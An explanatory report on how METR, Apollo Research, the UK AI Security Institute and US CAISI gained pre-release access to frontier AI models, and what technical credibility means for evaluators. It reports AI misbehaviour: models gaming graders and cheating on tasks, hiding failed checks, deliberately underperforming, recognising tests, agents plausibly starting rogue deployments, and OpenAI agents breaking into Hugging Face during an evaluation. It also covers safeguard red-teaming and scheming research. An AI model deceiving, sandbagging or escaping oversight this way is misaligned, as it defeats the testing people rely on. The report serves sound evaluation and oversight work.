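# Technical Credibility and Access to Unreleased Frontier AI Models

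## What pre-deployment access is and who seeks it

Pre-deployment access is permission for someone outside an AI company to test a model, or to see evidence about it, before the public can use it. It matters most for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose models as those able to perform a wide variety of tasks. The non-profit METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a recent frontier model, before its release and published a summary on 22 September 2026 (METR, *Updates*).

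Developers are companies that train frontier models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Evaluators are outside bodies that test those models or review the developers' safety evidence, such as METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Developers do most of the testing themselves, in private. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, pointed out that neither governments nor anyone else outside the developers could verify the results. In most cases no law has required developers to give evaluators access, so it is voluntary, and developers can refuse, limit or end it.

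### From training to release

Before training a new frontier model, a developer has nothing to test but can forecast what the model will be able to do, and an outsider could in principle check that forecast. Training begins with a very large amount of text and other data, then moves on to post-training, in which the model imitates worked examples and attempts tasks that earn it a reward for success. The developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. Consecutive checkpoints can behave quite differently. For example, one might reason about how its work will be graded far more often than the one before it.

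An outsider could come in here, while training is still going on. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes three ways of doing it:

- In a checkpoint evaluation, the evaluator tests intermediate checkpoints, either directly or by sending the developer a set of tests to run.
- In a data inspection, the evaluator examines what went into the training: the worked examples, the practice tasks, the rules for rewards and the records of the model's attempts.
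- In a process review, the developer hands over a log of what went wrong during training and what it changed in response.

The log matters because a developer that sees alarming reasoning can train the model on nicer-looking reasoning, and Apollo argues that after enough rounds this is hard to distinguish from training directly against the reasoning that evaluators hope to read.

That reasoning is the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. For instance, a model working on a programming task might write that the automatic checker reads only one output file, then produce code that fills in that file without solving the problem. An evaluator who sees only the finished code could miss this. Developers often hide the raw chain of thought from users, and large amounts of it are commercially valuable because a competitor could use them to train a rival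 model.

Most outside testing happens later, on the final or nearly final checkpoint. For some tests the evaluator wants a safeguards-off version, without refusals or protective filters, because a refusal reveals little about what the model could do if it complied. Developers may give CAISI, the US government's testing centre, models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

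The developer's own staff may already be using the model by then, often as an agent that writes code and runs tasks with little supervision. This internal use gives outside evaluators another opportunity for access, which need not be tied to a launch. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of release dates.

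The developer then releases the model, usually with a system card, a document that reports the model's capabilities and safety tests. For example, OpenAI's system card for its image generator DALL·E 3 describes the measures that keep users from making certain pictures. Testing can usefully continue after release, because a model's capabilities can still increase. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists several possible causes, including a new tool such as web search, the option for customers to train the model further, and a better agent framework built by someone else.

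### What a test before release can do

Testing a model before release can lead its developer to add safeguards before the public has access. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies launched models in 2025 with extra safeguards after pre-deployment testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Testing a month after launch might have led to the same safeguards, but anyone seeking that help would have had a month to use the models without them. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the release can't be undone, because nobody can recall the copies. The 2025 example is good evidence for testing early but weaker evidence for giving outsiders access, since the summary does not separate the companies' own tests from anyone else's.

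UK AISI offers a few possible reasons for outsiders, and not just the developer, to test a model before release. An evaluator with no stake in the launch can check the developer's claims and choose which risks to look for. It may find attacks on the safeguards that the developer missed, in time for the developer to block them. Early access also gives a government some warning of what is about to be released. UK AISI says the science is too young for a test to certify a model as safe. It also admits that it is far from drawing out everything a determined and well-resourced user could get a model to do.

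Testers also have little time. UK AISI's lightest tier of testing, which is automated, takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. The deepest tier, which involves domain experts and sometimes trials with human volunteers, takes several weeks. Testing a final checkpoint delays the launch, so developers have a reason to keep it brief. Models have also become better at telling tests from real use, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. Finding a problem before release is therefore much more informative than finding none.

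### METR's case for looking earlier

In January 2025 METR, whose own work consisted largely of pre-deployment tests, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that such tests come too late for some risks. Crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys make sense because the danger falls on the buyer, so the products harm nobody before they are sold. METR argues that a powerful AI model is different because merely possessing it or using it inside the company can endanger the public.

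METR describes three ways a model could cause harm before release. Somebody could steal it. Employees could secretly misuse it for ideological or practical reasons. Or the model itself, working as an agent inside the company, could pursue goals that nobody intended, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to computers outside the company's control. Testing in the last weeks before launch does little about theft and nothing about misuse or misbehaviour that has already happened. METR adds that a developer can take a model off the market or stop its staff from using it, but the risk of theft remains as long as the model exists. Society expects strict security from people who handle dangerous pathogens or nuclear technology long before anything leaves the laboratory, and METR wants the same for developers of the most powerful models.

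METR therefore recommends forecasting what a model will be able to do, testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, tightening security for the weights, monitoring internal agents, and publicly disclosing how the developer makes decisions. It says pre-deployment testing is probably necessary but insufficient on its own. It also criticises reliance on closed-door tests by a few select organisations. That criticism deserves some extra weight because METR is one of those organisations and the argument weakens its own standing.

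Earlier testing does not address all three dangers equally well. It cannot prevent theft. At best, the developer learns from an early result how much security the model needs, and must still put that security in place. Earlier access looks close to indispensable for dealing with agents that misbehave inside the company, and later events have made this danger much less hypothetical. In its 2026 exercise, METR concluded that agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but not to make them hard to shut down. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as METR described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). In a September 2026 post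 on *Our blog*, Apollo Research argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught that incident because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the deeper kind of assessment itself, but the chronology is hard to dispute.

### Four evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. Donations and a small contract from the European AI Office fund its work. It takes no money from AI companies but accepts a significant amount of free model use. METR became known for measuring what agents can do on a computer, and it now also studies whether they might act against human intentions and whether anyone would notice.

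Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Most of Apollo's tests measure what a model tends to do (propensity evaluations) rather than what it can do (capability evaluations). Apollo began in 2023 with philanthropic support, including a grant recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*. In January 2026, it announced its conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter, and a first round of investment to build monitoring products (Apollo Research, 2026).

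The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a publicly funded research organisation within the government's science department. It tests whether models could help with chemical and biological weapons or cyber-attacks, how well they act on their own, and how easily an attacker can break their safeguards. It is not a regulator and, according to its founding paper, is not responsible for release decisions.

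CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is also publicly funded, as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. It evaluates capabilities that could threaten national security, under voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three of these agreements in May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre has since changed its name, as NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows, but it signed those agreements as CAISI.

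### What technical credibility consists of

People often attribute these bodies' access to their technical credibility, meaning a reputation for competent, accurate and discreet evaluation, earned through published methods and past results. The term combines four things that an evaluator can have to quite different degrees.

An evaluator needs valid methods, meaning that its tests measure what it says they measure. UK AISI compares models with human experts or novices, checks its automatic graders against human ones, and tunes and scores a model on separate tasks so that the score isn't inflated. Validity is harder to establish in tests for scheming. Apollo Research concedes that nobody has yet seen a true schemer emerge in the wild, so it would be unclear how to test for one correctly even with perfect access.

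A record of accurate results counts separately from a sound method, because a method can be sound on paper and still give wrong answers. This record is also the hardest part for outsiders to judge, because they can compare a published prediction with what a model later does in public, but not a result that stays in a private report to the developer.

Evaluators also need to be able to keep secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Staff refer to an unreleased model only by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when both people in the conversation know which company made it, and only the researchers on that evaluation can see what the model writes. The policy warns against betting on prediction markets about topics on which staff may have inside knowledge. It also warns against confirming that METR does *not* have access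 to something, since a few such denials would let others infer what it does have access to. These measures don't make a leak impossible. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that year, one in which attackers stole a key to public models and another in which they probed METR's infrastructure. METR and its security consultants believe that no sensitive information got out. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that an evaluator also has to hide its test questions from the developer, or the test loses its value.

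Evaluators disagree about what independence requires. METR refuses payment for evaluations and does not take donations from employees of frontier AI companies. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research asks the companies it evaluates for a fair market price because it believes a healthy industry pays its auditors. It tries to limit the conflict of interest by refusing fees that depend on the result and barring anyone with a financial interest in a company from taking part in its evaluation. Government institutes don't need developers' money, but they answer to ministers. CAISI, for example, renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the secretary of commerce.

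METR's stricter rule about money does not guarantee its independence either. METR acknowledges that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected its judgement about which redactions to contest. The need for expertise can also make independence harder. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explained in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that judging developers' increasingly intricate safety arguments takes people who might otherwise work for those developers. A competent evaluator will therefore tend to hire from the same pool of people as the companies it examines, and its staff will probably have many friends there.

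It is hard to tell whether these four bodies gained access because they were credible, since access also produces credibility. Evaluators cannot build a record of testing unreleased models without access to them. Apollo Research describes the same problem for its proposed training-run assessments, where developers hesitate to open up to outsiders who lack expertise that they can only acquire through access. The first evaluators must therefore have been admitted on grounds other than a record. A government institute also has the backing of a state, which a non-profit cannot gain by publishing good papers. Even if credibility explained every invitation, the value of the access would still be in question because the developer can withdraw it.

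## How METR and Apollo Research gained access

METR's staff had access to unreleased models before the organisation took that name. In early 2023, they were the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI gave the team early versions of GPT-4 as part of its red-teaming, in which outside experts probed the model for dangerous behaviour before release. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI thanked about forty testers by name and noted that taking part did not mean endorsing its deployment plans. The ARC team also tested Anthropic's Claude.

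The team wanted to know whether a model could survive and spread without human help, for example by acquiring money and copying itself to new computers. The team could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for these tasks) and never received the version that OpenAI released. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), the team's later paper, compared an early GPT-4 with the released one and found that the released model completed a few more tasks, so the test before release had slightly understated what the public model could do. OpenAI conceded in GPT-4's system card that no one could reliably judge the risk until ARC had tested the final version and done its own fine-tuning.

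ARC announced in September 2023 that the team would leave, and in December it became METR, a standalone non-profit.

### The gap of 2023 and 2024

In 2024, a blogger who tracked the safety practices of AI companies argued that METR did not have regular early access to new models, as many people in AI safety assumed it did. According to the blogger, METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since. The blogger found only one recent case of a developer sharing an unreleased model with an outside evaluator of dangerous capabilities, when Google DeepMind gave UK AISI access, and considered that access minimal.

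The author also distinguished evaluation from red-teaming, which companies were more willing to advertise. In red-teaming, a developer typically gives several specialists about ten hours each to try whatever occurs to them. An evaluator brings a standard set of tests that may have taken thousands of hours to build. A company could therefore truthfully report that outsiders had tested its model even if nobody had systematically measured its dangerous capabilities.

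METR clarified at the end of May 2024 that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. The 2023 tests were informal pilots or research collaborations, all under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody formally expected the results to influence a decision about release. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. METR said it had no formal arrangement with any developer, though it was talking to several.

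The blog's "no special access" may be a little too strong, because METR said that companies had given it "some kinds of non-public access" and computing credits for research, though it didn't say when. But METR had no standing permission to test the next model, and its list of evaluations has no entry between March 2023 and August 2024.

The explanation may be partly practical. Anthropic said that working with METR had required significant science and engineering support. Someone familiar with the collaboration later said that Anthropic had been overhauling the systems that run its models, which made it hard to keep a model available to outsiders, and that both organisations kept changing their points of contact. METR's priorities also mattered, as it said that its main aim was to develop the science of evaluation and that it could do this without becoming an auditor.

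METR used the gap to publish methods. In December 2023 it offered bounties for difficult tasks to test AI agents on. In early 2024 it released a common format for such tasks, guidelines for getting the best performance out of a model, and an example of a full evaluation protocol. METR could do this work with publicly available models.

### The return of partnerships

The list in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* shows which evaluations involved the model's developer. A "partnership" on this list does not necessarily mean early access. METR's first partnership after the gap was with OpenAI on GPT-4o, but a forum post on the *GPT-4o System Card* describes METR's and Apollo Research's tests as post-deployment. The table below adds the timing of each test where other evidence establishes it.

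| Report published | Model | Developer's involvement | When METR tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March 2023 | GPT-4 and Claude | Partnership | Before release |
| 7 August 2024 | GPT-4o | Partnership | After release |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | Partnership | Before release |
| 30 October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | Partnership | Unclear; report came four months after release |
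| 31 January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | Partnership | o1 before release; Claude unclear |
| 12 February 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 | None | After release |
| 27 February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | Partnership | Before release |
| 5 March 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | None | After release |
| 4 April 2025 | Claude 3.7 | Partnership | Unclear; report came after release |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Partnership | Before release |
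| 27 June 2025 | DeepSeek and Qwen | None | After release |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Partnership | Before release |
| 19 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Partnership | Probably before release |
| 26 June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Partnership | Before release |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Partnership | Before release |

Some of these timings are inferred. OpenAI released o1-preview on the day METR's report appeared, according to Epoch AI's page on the model, so METR must have tested it before release. The same reasoning applies to o3 and o4-mini. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max appeared one day after the date Apollo gives for the system card, too soon for an evaluation that began after release. For o1, METR tested an earlier checkpoint, not the model that customers received.

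The models in these partnerships all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. The three reports without a developer's involvement covered Chinese models that METR could study once they were public. An unofficial summary page titled *METR* also describes a test that the list omits, of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

Access became deeper as well as more frequent. In February 2025, METR had only a week with an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 before the model's release. For GPT-5 that summer, it could use AI to review the model's reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says OpenAI also answered an assurance checklist, a set of questions meant to reveal anything about the model that would make the test results misleading. By June 2026, METR had much more access than it had been given for GPT-4. METR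 (2026) reports that OpenAI provided the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as a version without safeguards, the raw chain of thought, and written answers about the company's internal risks.

METR also began to assess things other than models. In October 2025 it published reviews of OpenAI's testing of its open-weight model gpt-oss and of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) set out a plan for regular assessments of whether the industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. That May, METR published the exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the first product of the plan to cover several companies at once. This work helps explain why the list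 of model evaluations has no entry between November 2025 and June 2026.

### What METR could offer

By 2025, METR had a set of tasks with human results to compare against. For its GPT-4o report, it used 77 tasks in 30 families. They ranged from answering a question from Wikipedia, which a person could do in a minute, to removing near-duplicates from a text dataset, which took about 23 hours. Most of the human times came from contractors with technical degrees and work experience, who worked in the same computer environments as the models. METR ran each model ten times on each task and compared the average score with what people achieved in a given time. It placed GPT-4o roughly level with people who had 30 minutes per task, but warned that the error bars were large. No task had more than two human attempts, and METR described some of the tasks as "toy". In March 2025, METR introduced a more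 developed suite, HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks).

METR turned this comparison with people into a single number, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR times people on many tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%. Those two points put β at about 1.4, so the curve predicts that the model would complete a two-hour task about one time in four.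 The two hours are human working time, and the model may take much more or less.

The measure was useful because it put models from different companies on one scale that a layperson could understand. METR could also build it using models already on the market, so it didn't need anyone's permission. On the first suite of 170 tasks, METR found that the horizon of the best agents had doubled about every seven months. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explains this result at length. A developer that let METR test a new model could learn where the model fell on a trend that people outside the company were already following.

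The time horizon has weaknesses, some of which METR pointed out from the start. Human completion time is an imperfect predictor of an agent's success, because some tasks are hard for AI for reasons unrelated to their length. The people who set the times usually know less about the project than an employee would, which can make a task look longer than it would be for that employee. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons of many hours are also hard to measure because someone has to build suitable tasks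 and pay people to complete them. By June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended so heavily on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat that METR considered none of the resulting figures robust.

METR also made it easier for developers to grant it access. It refused payment, and by 2026 its confidentiality rules went well beyond codenames. New staff practise keeping information confidential in individual training, where a colleague questions them as an outsider might. For each evaluation, METR makes a secret copy of its testing code that only the people on that project can open. It logs and reviews every slip and near miss. It also runs background checks on new hires, and its security controls contributed to a SOC 2 Type I certification, in which an outside auditor examines their design at one point in time.

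The policy also limits how staff talk about developers. Staff may point out that a company's published safety policy lacks something METR recommends, or compare two models' results on METR's tests. Outside official communication, they should avoid broad claims, such as that no company is close to a certain capability, because a listener could infer something about an unreleased model. METR published its account of these rules in February 2026, after most of the tests in the table, so the published policy cannot have persuaded OpenAI in 2024. But METR says it developed the measures over time, so developers may have known about them much earlier.

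### Apollo Research and scheming

Apollo Research launched on 29 May 2023 with no earlier tests of unreleased models to build on. It chose a narrower subject, scheming, from the beginning. In a talk on *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Apollo researcher Alexander Meinke explains that a scheming model also hides its true capabilities. Such a model might therefore deliberately fail an ordinary capability test.

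In July 2023, two months after its launch, Apollo Research addressed confidentiality by publishing the security norms under which it intended to audit frontier models. It then built a demonstration for the UK government's AI Safety Summit that autumn, in which a language model strategically deceived its user under pressure. Apollo Research (2024) recounts that the accompanying paper attracted attention from experts and the press. Apollo therefore had a public result on its chosen subject before its name appeared in any system card.

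The dated list on Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page begins with a test of GPT-4o in August 2024. Apollo used 14 tasks to measure the model's self-awareness, its ability to reason about what others believe, and its capacity to scheme. That test came after GPT-4o's release, so Apollo's first pre-release work was on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. Their system card appeared on 12 September 2024, a little over 15 months after Apollo's launch. Apollo's assessment of the full o1 followed in December, on the same day as a paper that tested six frontier models for in-context scheming, in which both the model's goal and the evidence of a conflict with its developers come from the material it is given.

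By July 2026, Apollo's list had 16 system cards, 12 of them from OpenAI. Anthropic first appeared in May 2025 with an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, though Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6. Meta's Muse Spark was added in May 2026. Apollo examined a near-final checkpoint of GPT-5.4, and for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol it could also compare the model with earlier checkpoints, which can show whether a tendency grew during development.

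### From testing models to joint research

Apollo's work with OpenAI went beyond testing finished or nearly finished models. In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI published a study of a training method intended to make models scheme less. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* explains that they measured scheming by looking for covert actions, meaning the deliberate withholding or distortion of information that matters to a task. For example, a model might hide a failed check from its user. They built environments to test for such actions and found problematic behaviour in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

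The training method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason about written rules, in this case on deception and covert action, before it acts. The training significantly reduced covert actions but did not eliminate them. Apollo warns that the result is hard to interpret because the models had become better at recognising its test environments as tests. The reduction could mean that the models had become more honest, or that they more often noticed they were being tested.

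Unlike an inspector who arrives shortly before a launch, Apollo helped develop a possible remedy in this project and then helped test whether it worked. This is a sensible way to learn about scheming, because an outsider with only the finished model cannot see how training changed it. But it also gave Apollo a stake in the method, so Apollo's results on that method are not a fully independent check.

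Apollo continued in this direction in 2026. A July paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, examines whether models misbehave less because they have become aligned or because they have become better at doing what they believe their grader rewards. It finds that the reinforcement learning developers use in production, which rewards a model for successful attempts, increases reward-seeking. Apollo tags the paper with OpenAI and o3, but its summary does not specify what OpenAI contributed. According to *Apollo Update May 2026*, evaluations of current models had already become the scheming team's second priority, behind research into whether and how scheming will arise in future models. Apollo's reason was that tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do.

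### Two routes to the same companies

METR offered developers a general measure of capability. It took longer to develop than Apollo's tests because it needed many tasks and many hours of paid human work, but it applied to any capable model from any company. Apollo specialised in testing for scheming, which few others were doing, and could start with a few well-designed scenarios. OpenAI's decision to build scheming tests jointly with Apollo suggests, though only indirectly, that the company did not already have everything it wanted in that area.

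The difference also made Apollo more dependent than METR on developers' cooperation. METR could keep its time horizon measurements up to date using public models, as its reports on DeepSeek and Qwen show. Apollo could also test public models for deception, but to study how training produces or removes scheming, it needed checkpoints that only a developer could supply.

Despite these differences, METR's and Apollo's access to OpenAI's models followed much the same timetable. Both contributed to the GPT-4o system card in August 2024, after the model's release, and both tested o1-preview before its release a month later. Only METR had taken part in the 2023 pilots, so changes at OpenAI probably affected the timing at least as much as anything either evaluator had achieved by then.

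## How government institutes gained access

In early 2023 the British government had almost no experience of testing AI models, but its prime minister could meet the heads of the leading companies. That year Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. Sunak recalled them saying that the speed of AI's progress surprised even them. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, traces the UK's testing institute back to this meeting. Unlike Apollo Research, which had to build something worth showing before any developer let it in, Britain had the developers' attention before it found people who could do the testing.

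### Building a team in Whitehall

The government launched the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and later renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. He recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the science department had only one AI researcher when he started, who advised the secretary of state. By May 2024, his team had more than 30 technical researchers. Geoffrey Irving, Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal directed the research, and Jade Leung, who had joined in October 2023, became chief technology officer.

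The team had close links with the security services from early on. Its advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the deputy national security adviser, alongside the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Two years later the institute had about 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Its interim director had been a senior AI officer at GCHQ.

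Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000). Many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies, according to The Star, and some describe the job as a "tour of duty". The institute therefore depends on people willing to take a large pay cut for a while, and it still struggles to recruit.

The government has backed AISI with £360 million (about $480 million). In November 2026, Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) put the American institute's funding at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British one's. That implies about $80 million (£60 million) a year for AISI, so £360 million would last about six years. The progress report mentions a £1.5 billion government investment in AI computing, but government and academia share it, so it is unclear how much AISI itself can use. A tester needs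 far less computing power than a developer because it does not train frontier models.

Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic, an example of how closely evaluators and developers overlap. After joining the government, he sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for a valuation of about $900 billion by May 2026, so he gave up a large gain by selling.

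Sunak announced on 2 November 2023 that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth remaining as chair. Infosecurity Magazine (2023) reported that the government wanted the institute to test models before and after release for risks ranging from social harms such as bias to a complete loss of human control. The institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. By 2026 its work also covered the manipulation of human behaviour.

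### What the companies agreed at Bletchley

Sunak made his announcement at the close of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which produced two agreements. Twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement about AI safety. A smaller group agreed to test the leading companies' models. Infosecurity Magazine lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK, the US and the European Union in this group, but not China.

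Eight companies joined the testing agreement: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google (including Google DeepMind), Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. They agreed to "deepen" governments' access to their future models before release, but did not commit to a particular model, date or minimum amount of access that a government could hold them to.

The campaign group PauseAI called the agreement a step in the right direction but warned against relying on pre-deployment testing alone. It argued that models can leak, that nobody knew how to test safely whether an AI could copy itself, and that such a model might escape the lab before release. Fourteen months later, METR made a similar case about dangers inside the company.

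### From a promise to regular testing

The AI Security Institute (AISI) first needed tests to run. In February 2024, it published a list of the tests it was developing and the risks it meant to measure. The chancellor announced in that year's Budget that it had also tested a frontier model before release. AISI did not name the model, but it may have been Google DeepMind's, because the blogger who tracked companies' safety practices found that Google DeepMind had given AISI some early access around that time.

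That was the only test of an unreleased model that Hogarth could report six months after Bletchley, although he wrote of "real engagement" from the leading companies. For its first published results, the institute tested models that were already public to show what it could do, much as METR did during its gap in access. It also released Inspect, its evaluation software, for anyone to use.

Firmer evidence of access came that summer, when AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and passed the results to the US institute, according to SC Media. The two governments had signed a memorandum in the spring committing their institutes to work together on testing, standards and research.

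Anthropic's work with the British and American institutes began with consultations and grew to include access to its systems at various stages of development, according to the company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Both teams tested several versions of the classifiers that Anthropic uses to catch attempts to get around Claude's safeguards, and the company was in daily contact with them during critical phases.

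AISI's work with OpenAI took a similar form. In May 2025, AISI began attacking the safeguards meant to stop people using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological weapons. AISI would probe a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would try again. The two teams met about once a week until the products came out in July and August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the collaboration as continuous and not tied to any one launch. OpenAI switched off its system for banning suspicious accounts so that the testers could continue.

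These accounts come from companies describing their own good conduct, but the AI Security Institute (AISI) confirmed the main point. It thanked both companies in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* for in-depth access that included non-public tools and details of their safeguards. There is less public evidence of such a close relationship with Google. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed in October 2026 that AISI was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

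### What a government can bring

To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon, a tester must know how people build such weapons, and much of that knowledge is secret. A developer or a non-profit can hire biologists and former hackers, but it can't buy classified information.

The clearest case is nuclear weapons, where Anthropic worked with US national laboratories and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, to develop a classifier that flags possible nuclear misuse. Anthropic said the government contributed the subject expertise and the company the technical capabilities. Anthropic has since applied the classifier to real conversations with Claude and plans to share the approach with other developers through an industry body.

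Classified tests also need secure buildings and computers, and staff with security clearance. The American agreements of May 2026 provide for testing in classified environments. According to NIST, evaluators from across the government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of AI and national security specialists from several agencies. A weapons expert could therefore help test a model without working for CAISI or revealing secrets to the developer.

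The institutes also have the authority of the state behind them, although AISI cannot order a company to do anything. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), signed by AISI's two directors, warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. Burnham cited the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier and planned to speak to Altman, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. METR can also write to a prime minister, but it cannot count on him to take up its case with the heads of the companies.

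The American government has more direct power. In June 2026, the Department of Commerce, which includes CAISI, imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a report that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic responded by restricting access for all users, including those in the United States. Two weeks later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) considers this use of export controls legally unsettled, because the models stay on American soil while people abroad use them over the internet. Still, although CAISI's agreements are voluntary, a developer deciding whether to cooperate knows that the department can restrict its sales.

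These advantages don't explain everything the institutes have done. Much of their work in 2025 consisted of attacks on software and safeguards, and a skilled private team might have done much of it without secret information. As a government body, AISI also keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies, so outsiders can't fully judge its quality. Even with state backing, AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained, according to The Star.

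### How AISI came to test Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public, fearing that the model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, according to The Star. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

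AISI's findings came six days after the announcement, but even its lightest tier of testing usually takes one to two weeks. AISI therefore probably started testing before the announcement, which would mean that Anthropic let a foreign government examine the model before most people knew it existed.

AISI was a sensible technical choice. It had been testing Anthropic's models for almost two years and had spent much of that time attacking the company's safeguards. It also had suitable tests for the danger that worried Anthropic, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. METR also tested a pre-release version of Mythos Preview, so Anthropic did not restrict outside testing to governments.

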